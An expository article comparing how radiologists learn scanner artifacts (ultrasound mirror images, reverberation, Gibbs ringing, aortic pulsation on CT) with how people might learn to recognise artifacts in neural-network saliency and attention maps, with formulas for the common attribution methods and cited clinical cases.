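# Training readers to recognise artifacts in saliency and attention maps: what radiology offers and where the comparison fails

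## What saliency and attention maps show, and what makes a pattern an artifact

People use saliency maps and attention maps to interpret neural networks, whose behaviour is hard to read directly from their millions of learned parameters. A saliency map scores each part of an input, such as each pixel of an image, by its estimated influence on one output of the model. An attention map shows the weights a transformer, the type of network behind current language models and many image models, uses to combine information from different parts of its input. Both usually appear as heatmaps, with warm colours for high values. Developers use them to debug models, and radiologists see them as overlays in software that reads scans. Some patterns in these maps are artifacts, meaning they come from the way software computes the map rather than from the model behaviour people take them to show. Radiologists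 train to recognise similar artifacts that scanners produce, and that training could be a template for teaching people to read heatmaps.

A chest X-ray shows the difficulty. For *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained the image classifier DenseNet-121 on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They print the heatmap for one image in which the classifier correctly flagged a lesion. They chose it as a typical case because its concentration of colour on the chest was close to the median for correct flags.

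One person might conclude from this heatmap that the output is sensitive to the highlighted pixels, and another that the model diagnoses by looking at the lung. The first conclusion describes a relation between input and output, while the second is a mechanism claim, a statement about how the model computes its output. A network that responds to the outline of a nodule and one that responds to tubing lying across the same spot could both put colour there, even though their mechanisms differ.

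### How software computes each map

S(x) is the score a model gives to one class, such as "lesion", for an image x, and xᵢ is a single pixel in that image.

The oldest of these maps is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began from a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear. Close to any one image, though, a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

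Gradientᵢ(x) = |∂S(x)/∂xᵢ|

The map shows how strongly the score would react to a tiny change in each pixel.

Raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivative jumps about at scales too small to matter, and they averaged it over n copies of the image with random noise added:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ Gradient(x + noise)

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image gives the typical sensitivity in a neighbourhood of that image. In tests, noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well, and using more than 50 copies changed the result little. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, shows that averaging signed gradients gives the exact gradient of a slightly different model, a blurred version of the original network. Averaging their absolute values does not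 give the gradient of any smoothed model.

Gradients have a second weakness, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a network of one input: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. But the function is already flat from x = 1 onwards, so at x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only thing that could have produced the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ (a reference input such as a black image) to the actual input:

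IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The values the map assigns to the pixels add up to the difference between S(x) and S(x′), a property called completeness. In the one-input example, the map assigns x the full difference of 1.

Grad-CAM, the method behind the lesion heatmap, works on the inside of the network. A convolutional network passes small learned filters over the image, and by its last convolutional layer it holds a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual feature. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each grid Aₖ by the average gradient of the score over its Z cells, add the weighted grids together and drop the negative values:

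αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i,j)

Grad-CAM(i,j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i,j))

The map shows roughly where the features that raise the score are active. In the chest X-ray network, the image is 320 by 320 pixels and the grids are 10 by 10, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. The software then stretches the grid over the X-ray. Even the modest reading, "sensitive to these pixels", is therefore slightly imprecise.

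That network's last step is also unusually simple. It averages each grid and takes a weighted sum of the averages, so the mean of the full map's 100 cells, before the software drops negative values, equals the class score minus a constant. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that the heatmap spatially rearranges evidence the score already summarises. It therefore can't serve as an independent check on the score.

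Occlusion is the simplest method to explain. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across the image and recorded the classifier's output at each position:

Occlusionₚ(x) = S(x) − S(x with patch p covered)

An occlusion map shows how far the model's score falls when each patch of the image is covered. It measures the change directly, without derivatives, but whoever makes the map still has to choose the patch size and what to cover the patch with.

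Attention maps need a few more terms. A transformer works on tokens, which in text are words or parts of words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that a transformer can classify images well if one cuts each image into square patches and feeds these in as a sequence. The transformer in the chest X-ray study received 400 patches per image plus one class token, from which it computed its answer. For each token the network computes three vectors, called query, key and value. As Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, define it, attention multiplies every query with every key, scales the products by the key length dₖ, and turns each row into positive weights that sum to one:

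Attention weights = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)

The weights show how much of each token's value vector goes into the mixture that another token receives. Each head performs one such calculation. A layer runs several heads in parallel, and the layers run in sequence. The encoder of the original transformer has six layers of eight heads, so it produces 48 tables of weights for a single sentence. An attention map is a selection from such tables or a combination of them. For images, a common choice is the last layer's attention from the class token to the patches, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes. Attention rollout instead multiplies the tables through all the layers.

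The attention formula does not include S. A saliency map starts from the output, whereas attention weights describe one intermediate step, and the network also carries information forward by routes that bypass attention. A heavily weighted token may contribute little to the output, and *AnswerMap* (2026) notes that high attention can fall on "sink" tokens irrelevant to the text.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and mechanism

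*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and colleagues, 2026), a review for practising radiologists, distinguishes two easily confused standards for judging heatmaps. Plausibility is how reasonable a map looks to a person, for example whether it marks the lesion a radiologist would mark. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what drives the model's output. A map can have either without the other. For example, classifiers for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, have learned to rely on the chest drains that doctors insert to treat it. For such a classifier, a map that highlighted the drain would be faithful but look wrong, while one that highlighted the collapsed lung would look right but mislead. Durak and colleagues consider the second case more worrying because no one can tell such a map from a faithful one by looking at it.

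In the chest X-ray study, Chapagai and colleagues found that a plausible heatmap was a poor guide to whether a prediction was correct. They scored each heatmap by how strongly its colour concentrated on the chest, then tested whether that score ranked correct flags above wrong ones, with 0.5 being chance. For the DenseNet classifier, the heatmap measure scored 0.484 at the training hospital, while the model's own confidence scored 0.646. On X-rays from Vietnam, the heatmap measure rose to 0.618, still below confidence, and much of the rise seems to come from a different mix of findings. Wrong flags also had maps on the chest, because strong but misleading evidence for a lesion lies there too. The test was coarse, since it counted colour anywhere on the chest as plausible and no radiologist judged the maps. The NIH labels are also noisy enough that some "wrong" flags were probably real lesions.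 Still, the study covered over 300,000 decisions per model, and it gives no support for trusting a prediction because the colour is in a sensible place.

Faithfulness varies with the model as well as the method. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) ran three tests on medical heatmaps, one of which hides patches of the image and checks whether the output changes. All the vision-language models tested (models that take images and text together) failed at least one test. The classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three, so some heatmaps do show which parts of the image the output depends on.

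The dispute over attention is older. Vaswani and colleagues hoped that attention would make models more interpretable, and they found heads whose behaviour seemed to follow sentence structure. *There is More to Attention* (2025) recounts the critics' reply that shuffling the weights often leaves the prediction unchanged. Defenders treat an attention pattern as one possible explanation among several, to be tested like any other. That position seems reasonable, but it does not justify reading a single attention map as an account of what the model did.

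A map may pass every test of faithfulness and still not support a claim about mechanism. Zeiler and Fergus describe a photograph of a car for which the strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer responded to text on the bodywork, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. An occlusion map of the output correctly marks the wheel. Someone who concluded from it that the network works by detecting wheels would miss the text feature and would not know how the network combines the two. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that they have not addressed interactions between input features or "the logic employed by the network".

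Other papers are worded less carefully. A caption in *Grad-CAM* describes the heatmap as "where the model has to look to make the particular decision". The 2026 review for radiologists, which warns at length against convincing heatmaps, also recommends saliency methods to find out "where the model is focusing". Looking and focusing are things people do to reach a judgement, so these words imply a claim about the model's mechanism before anyone has argued for it.

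### An artifact is relative to a claim

An artifact is a pattern in a picture that comes from how the picture was made and not from what someone takes it to show. The definition includes the reader's interpretation because the numbers behind a picture can be calculated correctly and still be misinterpreted.

Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(x₁, x₂), which outputs the smaller of two inputs. Take x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit, 1, to x₁ and none to x₂. A rival method from the economics of cost sharing gives each input a half. Occlusion, which here sets each input to zero in turn, gives each a full 1. All three results are calculated correctly. But a person who takes the zero in the first result to mean "the function ignores x₂" is wrong, since the function always compares the two inputs, and setting x₂ to zero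 would reduce the output to zero. The zero is an artifact under that reading, but it is correct if read as "small changes in x₂ made no difference along the straight line from the baseline".

There is no easy way to check a saliency map of a real network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, note that a saliency map assigns a number to every pixel to explain a single prediction, so infinitely many maps fit, and "importance" has no rigorous definition that would settle which is right. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method makes assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The right map also depends on the question. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, give the example of a husky, whose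 fur texture may matter to why a model chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but be irrelevant to why it chose "dog" over "cat".

It can be unclear whether a pattern is an artifact, as with the speckle in gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues said that the scattered pixels might faithfully describe what the network does or might be meaningless local variation in the derivatives, and that nobody can determine which in advance. Calling the speckle "noise" assumes the second explanation.

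### Artifacts in the map and artifacts in the input

In radiology, artifacts occur in the scan. A heatmap of a classifier's prediction can also contain artifacts of its own, and the two kinds call for opposite responses. Suppose a heatmap highlights a scanner label in the corner of an X-ray. If the highlight comes from the way the method handles sharp edges, it is an artifact in the map, and the label may have had no effect on the prediction. If the model really uses the label, because one hospital's scanner prints it and that hospital has sicker patients, the label is an artifact in the input, and the map correctly shows a problem that the developers need to know about.

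Dismissing a strange pattern can be as serious a mistake as believing it. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts the activity of drug molecules, several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores despite having different neighbours. They traced this apparent fault in the method to the network's architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. In another of their models, which sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, the map highlighted the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, an association the model had actually learned from an accident of the training data.

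The same team distinguishes artifacts of the data, of the network and of the method, and says that its axioms rule out artifacts of the method. That claim is too strong, because Integrated Gradients still depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey describe the usual all-zero baseline as often pathological for images, where black pixels are themselves features. Whatever axioms a method satisfies, readers still have to ask where a pattern came from, and they often can't tell by looking harder at the picture. Planting a shortcut can help, because the experimenter then knows in advance which feature the model uses.

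A heatmap does not contain a mechanism, so training cannot teach anyone to see one there. The narrower question is whether people can learn the known artifact patterns well enough to avoid claiming a mechanism, and still notice when a map highlights a real chest drain.

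## How radiologists learn artifacts: cause, appearance, mimic and check

Radiologists learn artifacts one at a time, and a complete entry for an artifact has four parts. The cause is how the scanner or its software produced the pattern, and the appearance is what the pattern looks like. The mimic is the real finding that someone could mistake the artifact for. The check is a change in how the operator makes the image, chosen to affect an artifact differently from a real finding.

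Radiologists learn an artifact's cause first because its appearance, mimic and check follow from it. A scanner records echoes, radio signals or X-ray intensities, and software calculates a picture from them. The calculation assumes that the signals travelled in a particular way and that the body kept still. When an assumption is false, the software draws something that isn't there or puts a real structure in the wrong place. Someone who knows the assumption can often predict where the error will appear.

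### The assumptions behind an ultrasound picture

An ultrasound probe sends short pulses of sound into the body and records the echoes. If an echo arrives a time t after its pulse, the software draws a dot at

depth = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of sound and the division by two accounts for the journey there and back. As *Contrast-Enhanced Sonography of the Liver* explains, current machines use 1540 metres per second for every tissue and treat every path as a straight line. Groves, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Introduction to neonatologist-performed echocardiography*, add that the picture also depends on an infinitely thin beam. The formula further requires each echo to come from a single reflection of the most recent pulse.

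None of these assumptions is quite true, and each produces its own artifacts when it fails. The examples below come from *Common and Uncommon Errors in Emergency Ultrasound* (Di Serafino, Iacobellis and colleagues, 2022) and *Artifacts in Musculoskeletal Ultrasonography* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2020).

| Assumption | How it fails | What appears |
|---|---|---|
| Sound travels at one speed | Fat carries sound more slowly | A false step in the outline of the diaphragm behind a fatty patch of liver |
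| Sound travels in a straight line | Sound bends where it crosses between tissues at an angle | A false tear in a healthy kidney |
| The beam is infinitely thin | Weak side beams hit a strong reflector | False sediment in the bladder |
| Each echo belongs to the latest pulse | An echo from a deep wall arrives after the next pulse has left | False partitions inside a large cyst |
| Sound reflects once | Sound bounces between reflectors | A mirror image or a series of repeated lines |

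Some of these errors are easy to calculate. Sound travels through fat at about 1450 metres per second, so a three-centimetre layer of fat makes everything behind it appear about two millimetres too deep.

### Mirror images

A three-day-old baby had a cephalhaematoma, a pool of blood between the skull and its covering membrane. Ultrasound showed a second dark, lens-shaped area directly beneath the first, inside the skull. An epidural haematoma, bleeding between the skull and the outer lining of the brain, would look like this and can be an emergency. In *Mirror-image Artifact of a Cephalhematoma Mimicking an Epidural Hematoma in a Newborn*, Van Snick, Valgaeren and Claikens (2022) found the second area curious because the birth had not been traumatic and the baby had no neurological symptoms.

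The second haematoma was a copy of the first. Bone reflects sound strongly, and some of the sound that bounced off the skull hit the scalp swelling on its way back up, bounced down to the bone again and then returned to the probe. Suppose the bone lies at depth d and part of the swelling lies a distance h in front of it. The direct echo travels 2(d − h), so the software correctly draws that part at depth d − h. The longer path is d + h + h + d, or 2(d + h), so the software draws a second dot at depth d + h. The copy therefore appears as far beyond the bone as the original lies in front of it.

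Real copies are less regular than this geometry suggests. Van Snick and colleagues warn that a copy may be weaker than the original or distorted, and may appear in an image that doesn't include the original. Sometimes readers can recognise a copy by an anatomical landmark. In one scan published by Di Serafino and colleagues, a mirror image of the liver beyond the diaphragm looks like consolidation, meaning lung tissue in which fluid or cells have replaced the air. But the supposed lung contains a copy of a hepatic vein, which is a liver vessel.

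Radiologists can test for a mirror image in three ways. Tilting the probe changes the path of the sound and may make the copy disappear. Gentle pressure flattens the scalp swelling and its copy together, but should not flatten blood beneath the bone. Doppler ultrasound, which detects moving blood, can show normal brain circulation inside the supposed haematoma.

Tilting the probe did not clearly rule out a haematoma in this baby, so the doctors ordered a CT scan, which showed the scalp swelling and nothing abnormal inside the skull. CT could rule out a haematoma because it uses X-rays, which stray echoes cannot affect. But CT also exposes a newborn to radiation, and Van Snick and colleagues do not report trying compression or Doppler first.

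The same artifact misled doctors examining a basketball player with an infected elbow. His ultrasound showed an abscess of about 13 millilitres, and the first report suspected that it extended into the bone. A staff radiologist recognised the apparent extension as a mirror image. In *A Case of a Mirror Image Artifact in the Forearm*, Dewilde and Brys (2024) note that when the operator presses on such an abscess, the pus moves simultaneously in the original and the copy. They call this an argument in favour of an artifact, but it is not conclusive, because pus in a connected cavity might also move.

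### Reverberation

Sound can also bounce back and forth between a strong reflector and the face of the probe. If the reflector lies at depth d, the first echo returns after a time 2d/c and the software draws it correctly at d. Part of that echo bounces off the probe, travels down again and returns after 4d/c, so a second line appears at 2d. After n round trips the time is 2nd/c, and the formula gives

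depth of line n = c × (2nd/c) / 2 = n × d

The lines are therefore equally spaced, and the spacing equals the distance from the probe to the reflector. With a reflector two centimetres down, echoes arrive after about 26, 52 and 78 microseconds, and lines appear at two, four and six centimetres. The lines fade with depth because the sound loses energy at each reflection. Lee (2016), in *Lung ultrasound*, describes this pattern below the pleural line, the bright line at the lung surface. Doctors call the repeated lines there A-lines.

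The sound may instead bounce between two surfaces inside the body, a distance s apart. Each extra round trip delays the echo by 2s/c, so the lines appear s apart in the image. When s is small, as in the shaft of a needle, the lines are close together and form a tapering streak that radiologists call a comet tail.

In one scan from Di Serafino and colleagues, reverberation from the abdominal wall falls across the edge of the right kidney and looks like a haematoma beneath the kidney's outer covering. A reader can check by changing the angle of the probe so that the sound no longer bounces between parallel surfaces. The false haematoma should then weaken or vanish, while real blood would remain. The reader can also measure the spacing on the existing scan, because the first repeated echo appears at twice the depth of the surface that produced it, and a real layer of tissue would lie there only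 by coincidence.

Doctors are still describing new artifacts. Cao, Sun and Baston (2025), in *Rib Reverberation*, describe a 77-year-old woman with inflamed lungs whose ultrasound showed evenly spaced horizontal lines beneath a rib, where bone normally casts a dark shadow. The lines looked like A-lines, which suggest air-filled lung, but a correctly aligned view showed signs of disease. A search of the literature back to 1975 turned up no clear description of the pattern, although it was visible, without comment, in a published image of a normal scan.

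Cao and colleagues distinguish the lung surface from a rib artifact by watching the patient breathe, because only the lung surface slides. This check can mislead someone who has already mistaken the rib for the lung surface, because they would see no sliding and might diagnose a collapsed lung.

### Gibbs ringing

An MRI scanner measures the strengths of many wave patterns, from broad to fine, that add up to the image, rather than individual pixels. Broad waves supply most of the contrast and fine waves sharpen the edges. A perfectly sharp edge would need infinitely fine waves, but scanning time is limited, so the scanner stops at some finest wave. The reconstruction then treats the strengths of all finer waves as zero.

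The result is a set of ripples beside each sharp edge, called Gibbs ringing. For an edge where the true signal jumps from 0 to 1, the reconstructed signal at distance x from the edge is

I(x) = 1/2 + (1/π) Si(πx/Δ)

Here Δ is the width of a pixel and Si is the sine integral, a standard function that rises, overshoots and settles in shrinking ripples. The signal peaks at 1.09 at x = Δ, where Si(π) is about 1.85, and dips to −0.09 on the dark side. *Cardiovascular magnetic resonance artefacts* (Ferreira, Gatehouse and colleagues, 2013), a review for clinicians, gives the same overshoot and undershoot of about 9 per cent. Pixel width enters the formula only through the ratio x/Δ, so halving it halves the width of the ripples and leaves their height unchanged.

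The 9 per cent undershoot is a percentage of the step in brightness, which may be much larger than the signal on the dark side. In heart scans, doctors inject a contrast agent and look for perfusion defects, dark areas of muscle that blood is not reaching. When the agent first arrives, the blood inside the heart is far brighter than the muscle around it. Ferreira and colleagues simulate blood three times as bright as muscle. If muscle has a signal of 1, the step is 2, and the undershoot removes 0.18, or 18 per cent of the muscle's signal, along its inner border, where a real perfusion defect can also appear.

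Changing the pixel size can reveal ringing because it moves the ripples without moving the anatomy. *Detailed T1-Weighted Profiles from the Human Cortex Measured in Vivo* applies this check to the brain, where thin bands in the cortex could be real layers or ringing from the cortex's edges. The study measures the distances between peaks and valleys in the signal on scans with 0.5 mm and 0.8 mm voxels (three-dimensional pixels). If ringing caused the peaks, those distances should differ systematically between the scans. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of voxel size, because the scans came from magnets of different strengths, which could also alter the signal.

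Shifting the pixel grid is another way to check for this artifact. Ferreira, Gatehouse and colleagues (2009), in *Variability of perfusion dark rim artifacts due to Gibbs ringing*, took raw data from four heart scans with a dark rim and shifted the image in steps of an eighth of a pixel before reconstructing it. Shifts smaller than one pixel greatly changed the artifact's appearance. The appearance of a patch of muscle with poor blood supply would not depend on where the grid fell.

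A dark rim may have more than one cause. Heart motion during the scan can produce bands that resemble Gibbs ringing but are typically darker, and these can lie on top of the ringing. *Artifacts in cardiac T1 and T2 mapping techniques*, a 2025 review, warns that people can confuse the two. Showing that Gibbs ringing causes part of a rim therefore does not explain the whole rim.

Software could filter out the ripples, but filtering blurs the image, and heart scans already have limited sharpness. Hospitals therefore seldom use it, and Ferreira and colleagues suggest leaving the artifact in and relying on experts who can tell it from a real defect. Radiologists learn to recognise many artifacts because removing them by technical means would require giving up something else they need, such as sharpness.

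### Pulsation of the aorta

CT software combines X-ray measurements from many angles around the patient, which works properly only if the body stays still while the scanner turns. The aorta, the large artery that leaves the heart, moves with every beat. At 127 beats a minute, a heartbeat lasts just under half a second, and a scanner may take about as long to turn once. *Pulsation-related motion artifact of the external iliac artery mimicking localized dissection* (Miyara, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which one turn took 0.4 seconds. Because the aorta moves during the turn, measurements from different angles show its wall in different positions.

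The combined picture may show a thin curved line inside the aorta. An aortic dissection also looks like a thin line, because blood enters through a tear in the inner layer of the wall and lifts a flap of it. Pulsation artifacts are worst in the section of the aorta nearest the heart. A dissection there carries a 40 to 60 per cent risk of death within 48 hours, so doctors have good reason to act quickly.

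Huesgen, Gul and Norman (2017), in *Aortic Pseudo-dissection*, describe a 21-year-old woman who came to an emergency department with an asthma attack and a pulse of 127. A blood test for clotting was abnormal, so the doctors ordered a CT scan of the arteries in her lungs. Repeated doses of asthma medication kept her heart racing during the scan, which seemed to show a dissection of the aorta. The doctors prepared her for emergency surgery, but the surgeons called it off when an ultrasound probe in her oesophagus showed no dissection flap.

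The standard check is ECG gating, which uses a recording of the heart's electrical activity to time the scan. The scanner can collect data throughout the heartbeat and let software select the phase with the least motion, or it can switch on the X-rays only when that phase is predicted. On a gated scan, an artifact should disappear and a real flap should become sharper. *Misdiagnosis of Aortic Dissection Due to Streak Artifact in the Descending Aorta* (Santanda, Nakamura and Ito, 2024) describes a motorcyclist whom doctors treated for a traumatic dissection until a gated scan the next day showed a normal aorta. Earlier reports had described such streaks as usually confined to one or two slices. His streak ran through five, so that rule of thumb would have suggested a real tear.

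Repeating the same scan cannot rule out an artifact, because the same cause can produce it again. Miyara and colleagues describe a patient with an apparent tear in a pelvic artery, visible in all three phases of her first CT scan and again three weeks later. Neither examination used gating. Moving MRI images then showed that the artery shifted about six millimetres with each pulse and was not torn.

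In *Comparing the Diagnostic Performance of ECG Gated versus Non-Gated CT Angiography*, Budeanu, Broemmer and colleagues (2022) measured how much gating helps. They showed 66 readers (39 medical students, 15 trainee radiologists and 12 specialists) images from 14 patients, half of whom had a dissection. On normal scans, the readers were correct 46.36 per cent of the time with gating and 6.67 per cent without. The table shows how well readers agreed with each other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

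| Readers | With gating | Without gating |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.319 | 0.173 |
| Trainee radiologists | 0.481 | 0.260 |
| Specialists | 0.498 | 0.227 |

Specialists reading ungated scans agreed with each other less than students reading gated ones. When specialists saw the same image again, they were also less consistent with their earlier answers without gating (0.593) than with it (0.82).

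The direction of these results is convincing, but their exact sizes are not. The gated and ungated images came from different small groups of patients, so harder cases could explain some of the gap. Readers saw the images in an online survey without clinical information and answered on a five-point scale of certainty. Budeanu and colleagues do not explain how they converted these answers into agreement, so the 6.67 per cent does not mean that readers saw a dissection in the other 93 per cent.

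Gating is not routine, despite these advantages. Ramirez-Garcia, Jaramillo and colleagues (2026), in *Acute Traumatic Aortic Injury*, recommend it for stable trauma patients but list several obstacles: longer scans, extra radiation, the need for patients to hold their breath, and a shortage of suitable scanners and staff. According to *Aorta unveiled*, evidence supports gating's superiority for the part of the aorta near the heart but not for the parts further down.

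Ultrasound, which settled the asthma case, can also produce artifacts that look like flaps. *Recognition of Ultrasound Artifact Mimicking Pulmonary Artery Dissection* cites a study in which 55 per cent of patients with a suspected aortic dissection had artifacts that doctors had to distinguish from a real flap. A second imaging method is still valuable because its artifacts have different causes, so the two methods are unlikely to show the same false line in the same place.

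### Real disease dismissed as an artifact

People who know about artifacts can make the opposite mistake and dismiss real disease as an artifact. Nagra, Coulden and McMurtry (2013), in *A type A aortic dissection missed by non-cardiac gated contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, describe a 57-year-old man with sudden chest discomfort and a family history of dissection. His ungated CT scan showed lines just above the heart. The radiologists interpreted them as a normal aortic valve blurred by motion, but they were a dissection flap. Doctors treated him for a heart problem with drugs that prevent clotting, which can be harmful in a dissection. Doctors at a second hospital, still suspicious because of his symptoms and family history, examined him with ultrasound and found the tear. He had surgery 21 hours after first seeking help.

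Specialists later reprocessed the original CT data into a three-dimensional view, which showed that the lines lay too high to be parts of the valve. The first scan had contained this evidence, but nobody tested the explanation "valve plus motion artifact" because it seemed good enough.

*Pitfalls in Suspected Acute Aortic Syndrome* (Meier, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2015) describes a 53-year-old man with chest pain whose irregular heartbeats made gating fail, so the hospital scanned him without it. The radiologists saw a small bright spot in the wall of the aorta and judged it to be a motion artifact, a reasonable guess for an ungated scan. An MRI scan ordered to look for inflammation of the heart happened to show an ulcer in the aortic wall, and a properly gated CT scan confirmed it exactly where they had seen the bright spot. Minutes later the man had a seizure and needed about 20 minutes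 of resuscitation. Surgeons then found an extensive dissection, but he survived.

Calling a finding an artifact is a diagnosis, and it needs as much evidence as calling it a dissection. If a scan is prone to an artifact, the artifact is a more likely explanation, but there could still be disease in the same spot. In both cases, the pattern matched the appearance described in the artifact entry, and the radiologists did not do the check.

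### Artifacts as diagnostic signs

Some artifacts are useful because their cause is itself a sign of disease. A gallstone absorbs and reflects so much sound that little returns from behind it, which leaves a dark band, or shadow, in the ultrasound image. The shadow is good evidence that something is blocking the sound, but it is an artifact if someone reads it as anatomy, because the tissue has no real gap there. *Ultrasound of the Gallbladder*, a 2025 review, describes gallstones by their bright, curved surface and the shadow behind it, and gives ultrasound a sensitivity above 95 per cent and a specificity of about 100 per cent for finding them. A missing shadow also helps distinguish polyps from stones. According to *Gallbladder polyps and adenomyomatosis*, true polyps do not cast a shadow, although some cholesterol polyps do.

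Gas produces a ring-down artifact. A pulse of sound vibrates the fluid trapped between tiny bubbles, and the fluid keeps vibrating after the pulse has passed. The software processes this late sound as echoes from increasing depths and draws a bright vertical streak. Wu and colleagues note that such streaks can appear in infections under the skin when bacteria have produced gas.

Lung ultrasound depends almost entirely on artifacts. Air reflects about 99.9 per cent of the sound that reaches it, so the picture below the surface of a healthy lung contains no real anatomy. *Thoracic Ultrasound* reports that doctors once thought this made lung imaging impossible. They now use the artifacts to assess how much air and fluid the lung contains. Ring-down streaks from the lung surface, called B-lines, appear when fluid builds up in the tissue, and more than three in the space between two ribs may mean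 disease. Lee advises turning off the filters that remove artifacts, because they would also remove these signs.

One artifact can mimic another that is useful for diagnosis. On lung ultrasound, Z-lines look like B-lines but come from outside the lung and have no clinical significance. Z-lines fade with depth and stay still as the patient breathes, while B-lines reach the bottom of the screen and move with the lung.

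In a similar example from MRI, turbulent fluid gives a weak signal, and the resulting dark patches in the spaces around the brain can look like abnormal blood vessels. Surgeons sometimes treat a build-up of fluid in the brain by making a hole in the floor of one of the brain's chambers. After that operation, a dark jet at the hole shows that fluid is flowing through it (Pai, Boutet and colleagues, 2025, *Differentiating CSF flow artifacts from pathology*).

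### The general form of an entry

Published entries vary in layout. Lee's table gives the mechanism, appearance, significance and mimics of lung artifacts. A table by Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues lists how to recognise and avoid six artifacts in scans of the aorta. Neither table has all four parts, but together they supply most of what a reader needs when an image is doubtful. The table below gives the general form, with an example of a spinal MRI artifact from Pai and colleagues.

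| Part | What it should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The assumption that failed, and why | Repeated radio pulses weaken the signal from whatever stays in the scanned region. Fluid that has just flowed in has missed those pulses and gives a strong signal. |
| Appearance | What the cause predicts, with measurements where possible | Fluid around the spinal cord is bright in the first slices and fades in later ones. |
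| Mimic | The real finding it resembles, and when confusion is likely | Bleeding around the cord, especially after an injury |
| Check | A change to the scan, with a predicted result for each explanation | On a gradient-echo scan, which is sensitive to blood products, bleeding leaves an enlarged dark area and flowing fluid does not. |

The cause of an artifact is usually known because engineers know how the software calculates the picture, except where a trained network does part of the reconstruction. An entry without a cause can still be useful, as the one for the rib artifact was while its mechanism was uncertain, but readers are less able to predict where else the pattern might appear.

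The check needs the most care, because some methods that remove an artifact do not help to identify it. Wu and colleagues mention that turning down the amplification behind a reflective surface reduces a mirror image. This would also dim a real structure at that depth, so fading would not show that a pattern is an artifact. Filtering an MRI scan has the same weakness, since it smooths away Gibbs ripples but could also blur a thin perfusion defect. Pressing on a scalp haematoma is a better check because the two explanations predict different results. A mirror image beneath the bone should flatten with the haematoma, but a separate pool of blood there should not.

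## Known artifacts in saliency maps

Readers can predict a saliency map's artifacts from the choices behind it, much as they can predict an ultrasound picture's artifacts from the assumptions behind it. Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between current methods to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input to compare with, which path to follow between the two, which nearby inputs count as local, and what quantity to pass back through the layers. They also propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices.

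Of the six artifacts below, those choices explain outlines, speckle and blank regions. Grid texture and smooth blobs come largely from the network's architecture. Display effects arise after the calculation, when software turns the numbers into colours.

### Outlines from guided backpropagation and deconvnet

Backpropagation computes a gradient by working backwards from the class score through the layers. At every ReLU, a rule determines whether the signal continues. Deconvnet (Zeiler and Fergus) and guided backpropagation (Springenberg et al., 2014) change that rule.

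| Method | The backward signal passes a ReLU if |
|---|---|
| Gradient | the unit was active when the network processed the image |
| Deconvnet | the signal is positive |
| Guided backpropagation | both conditions hold |

Discarding negative signals makes the maps much cleaner, but Wang and colleagues point out that the maps then cannot show evidence against a class.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why the result looks so much like the original picture. They began with a small convolutional network whose weights are random, so it has learned nothing. Take one patch y of the image. Each filter wᵢ contributes to the class score through a later weight vᵢ, and only the filters that match the patch, those with wᵢ·y > 0, are active. At that patch the two methods give

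Gradient = Σ vᵢ wᵢ, over the active filters

Guided backpropagation = Σ max(vᵢ, 0) wᵢ, over the active filters

Every active filter points at least slightly in the direction of the image patch y. When many of these filters are summed with positive coefficients vᵢ, the components in other directions cancel, leaving a multiple of y. Guided backpropagation makes all the coefficients positive, so repeating the calculation for every patch reconstructs the image, regardless of the class chosen. In the ordinary gradient, positive and negative coefficients are equally common, so the sum is noise.

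The reconstruction needs few filters because each covers only a small patch of the image. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units. Deconvnet doesn't use information about which filters were active, so it produces noise in the same small network. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, restores much of that information because the largest value usually belongs to an active filter. The exceptions may explain the odd texture in deconvnet maps.

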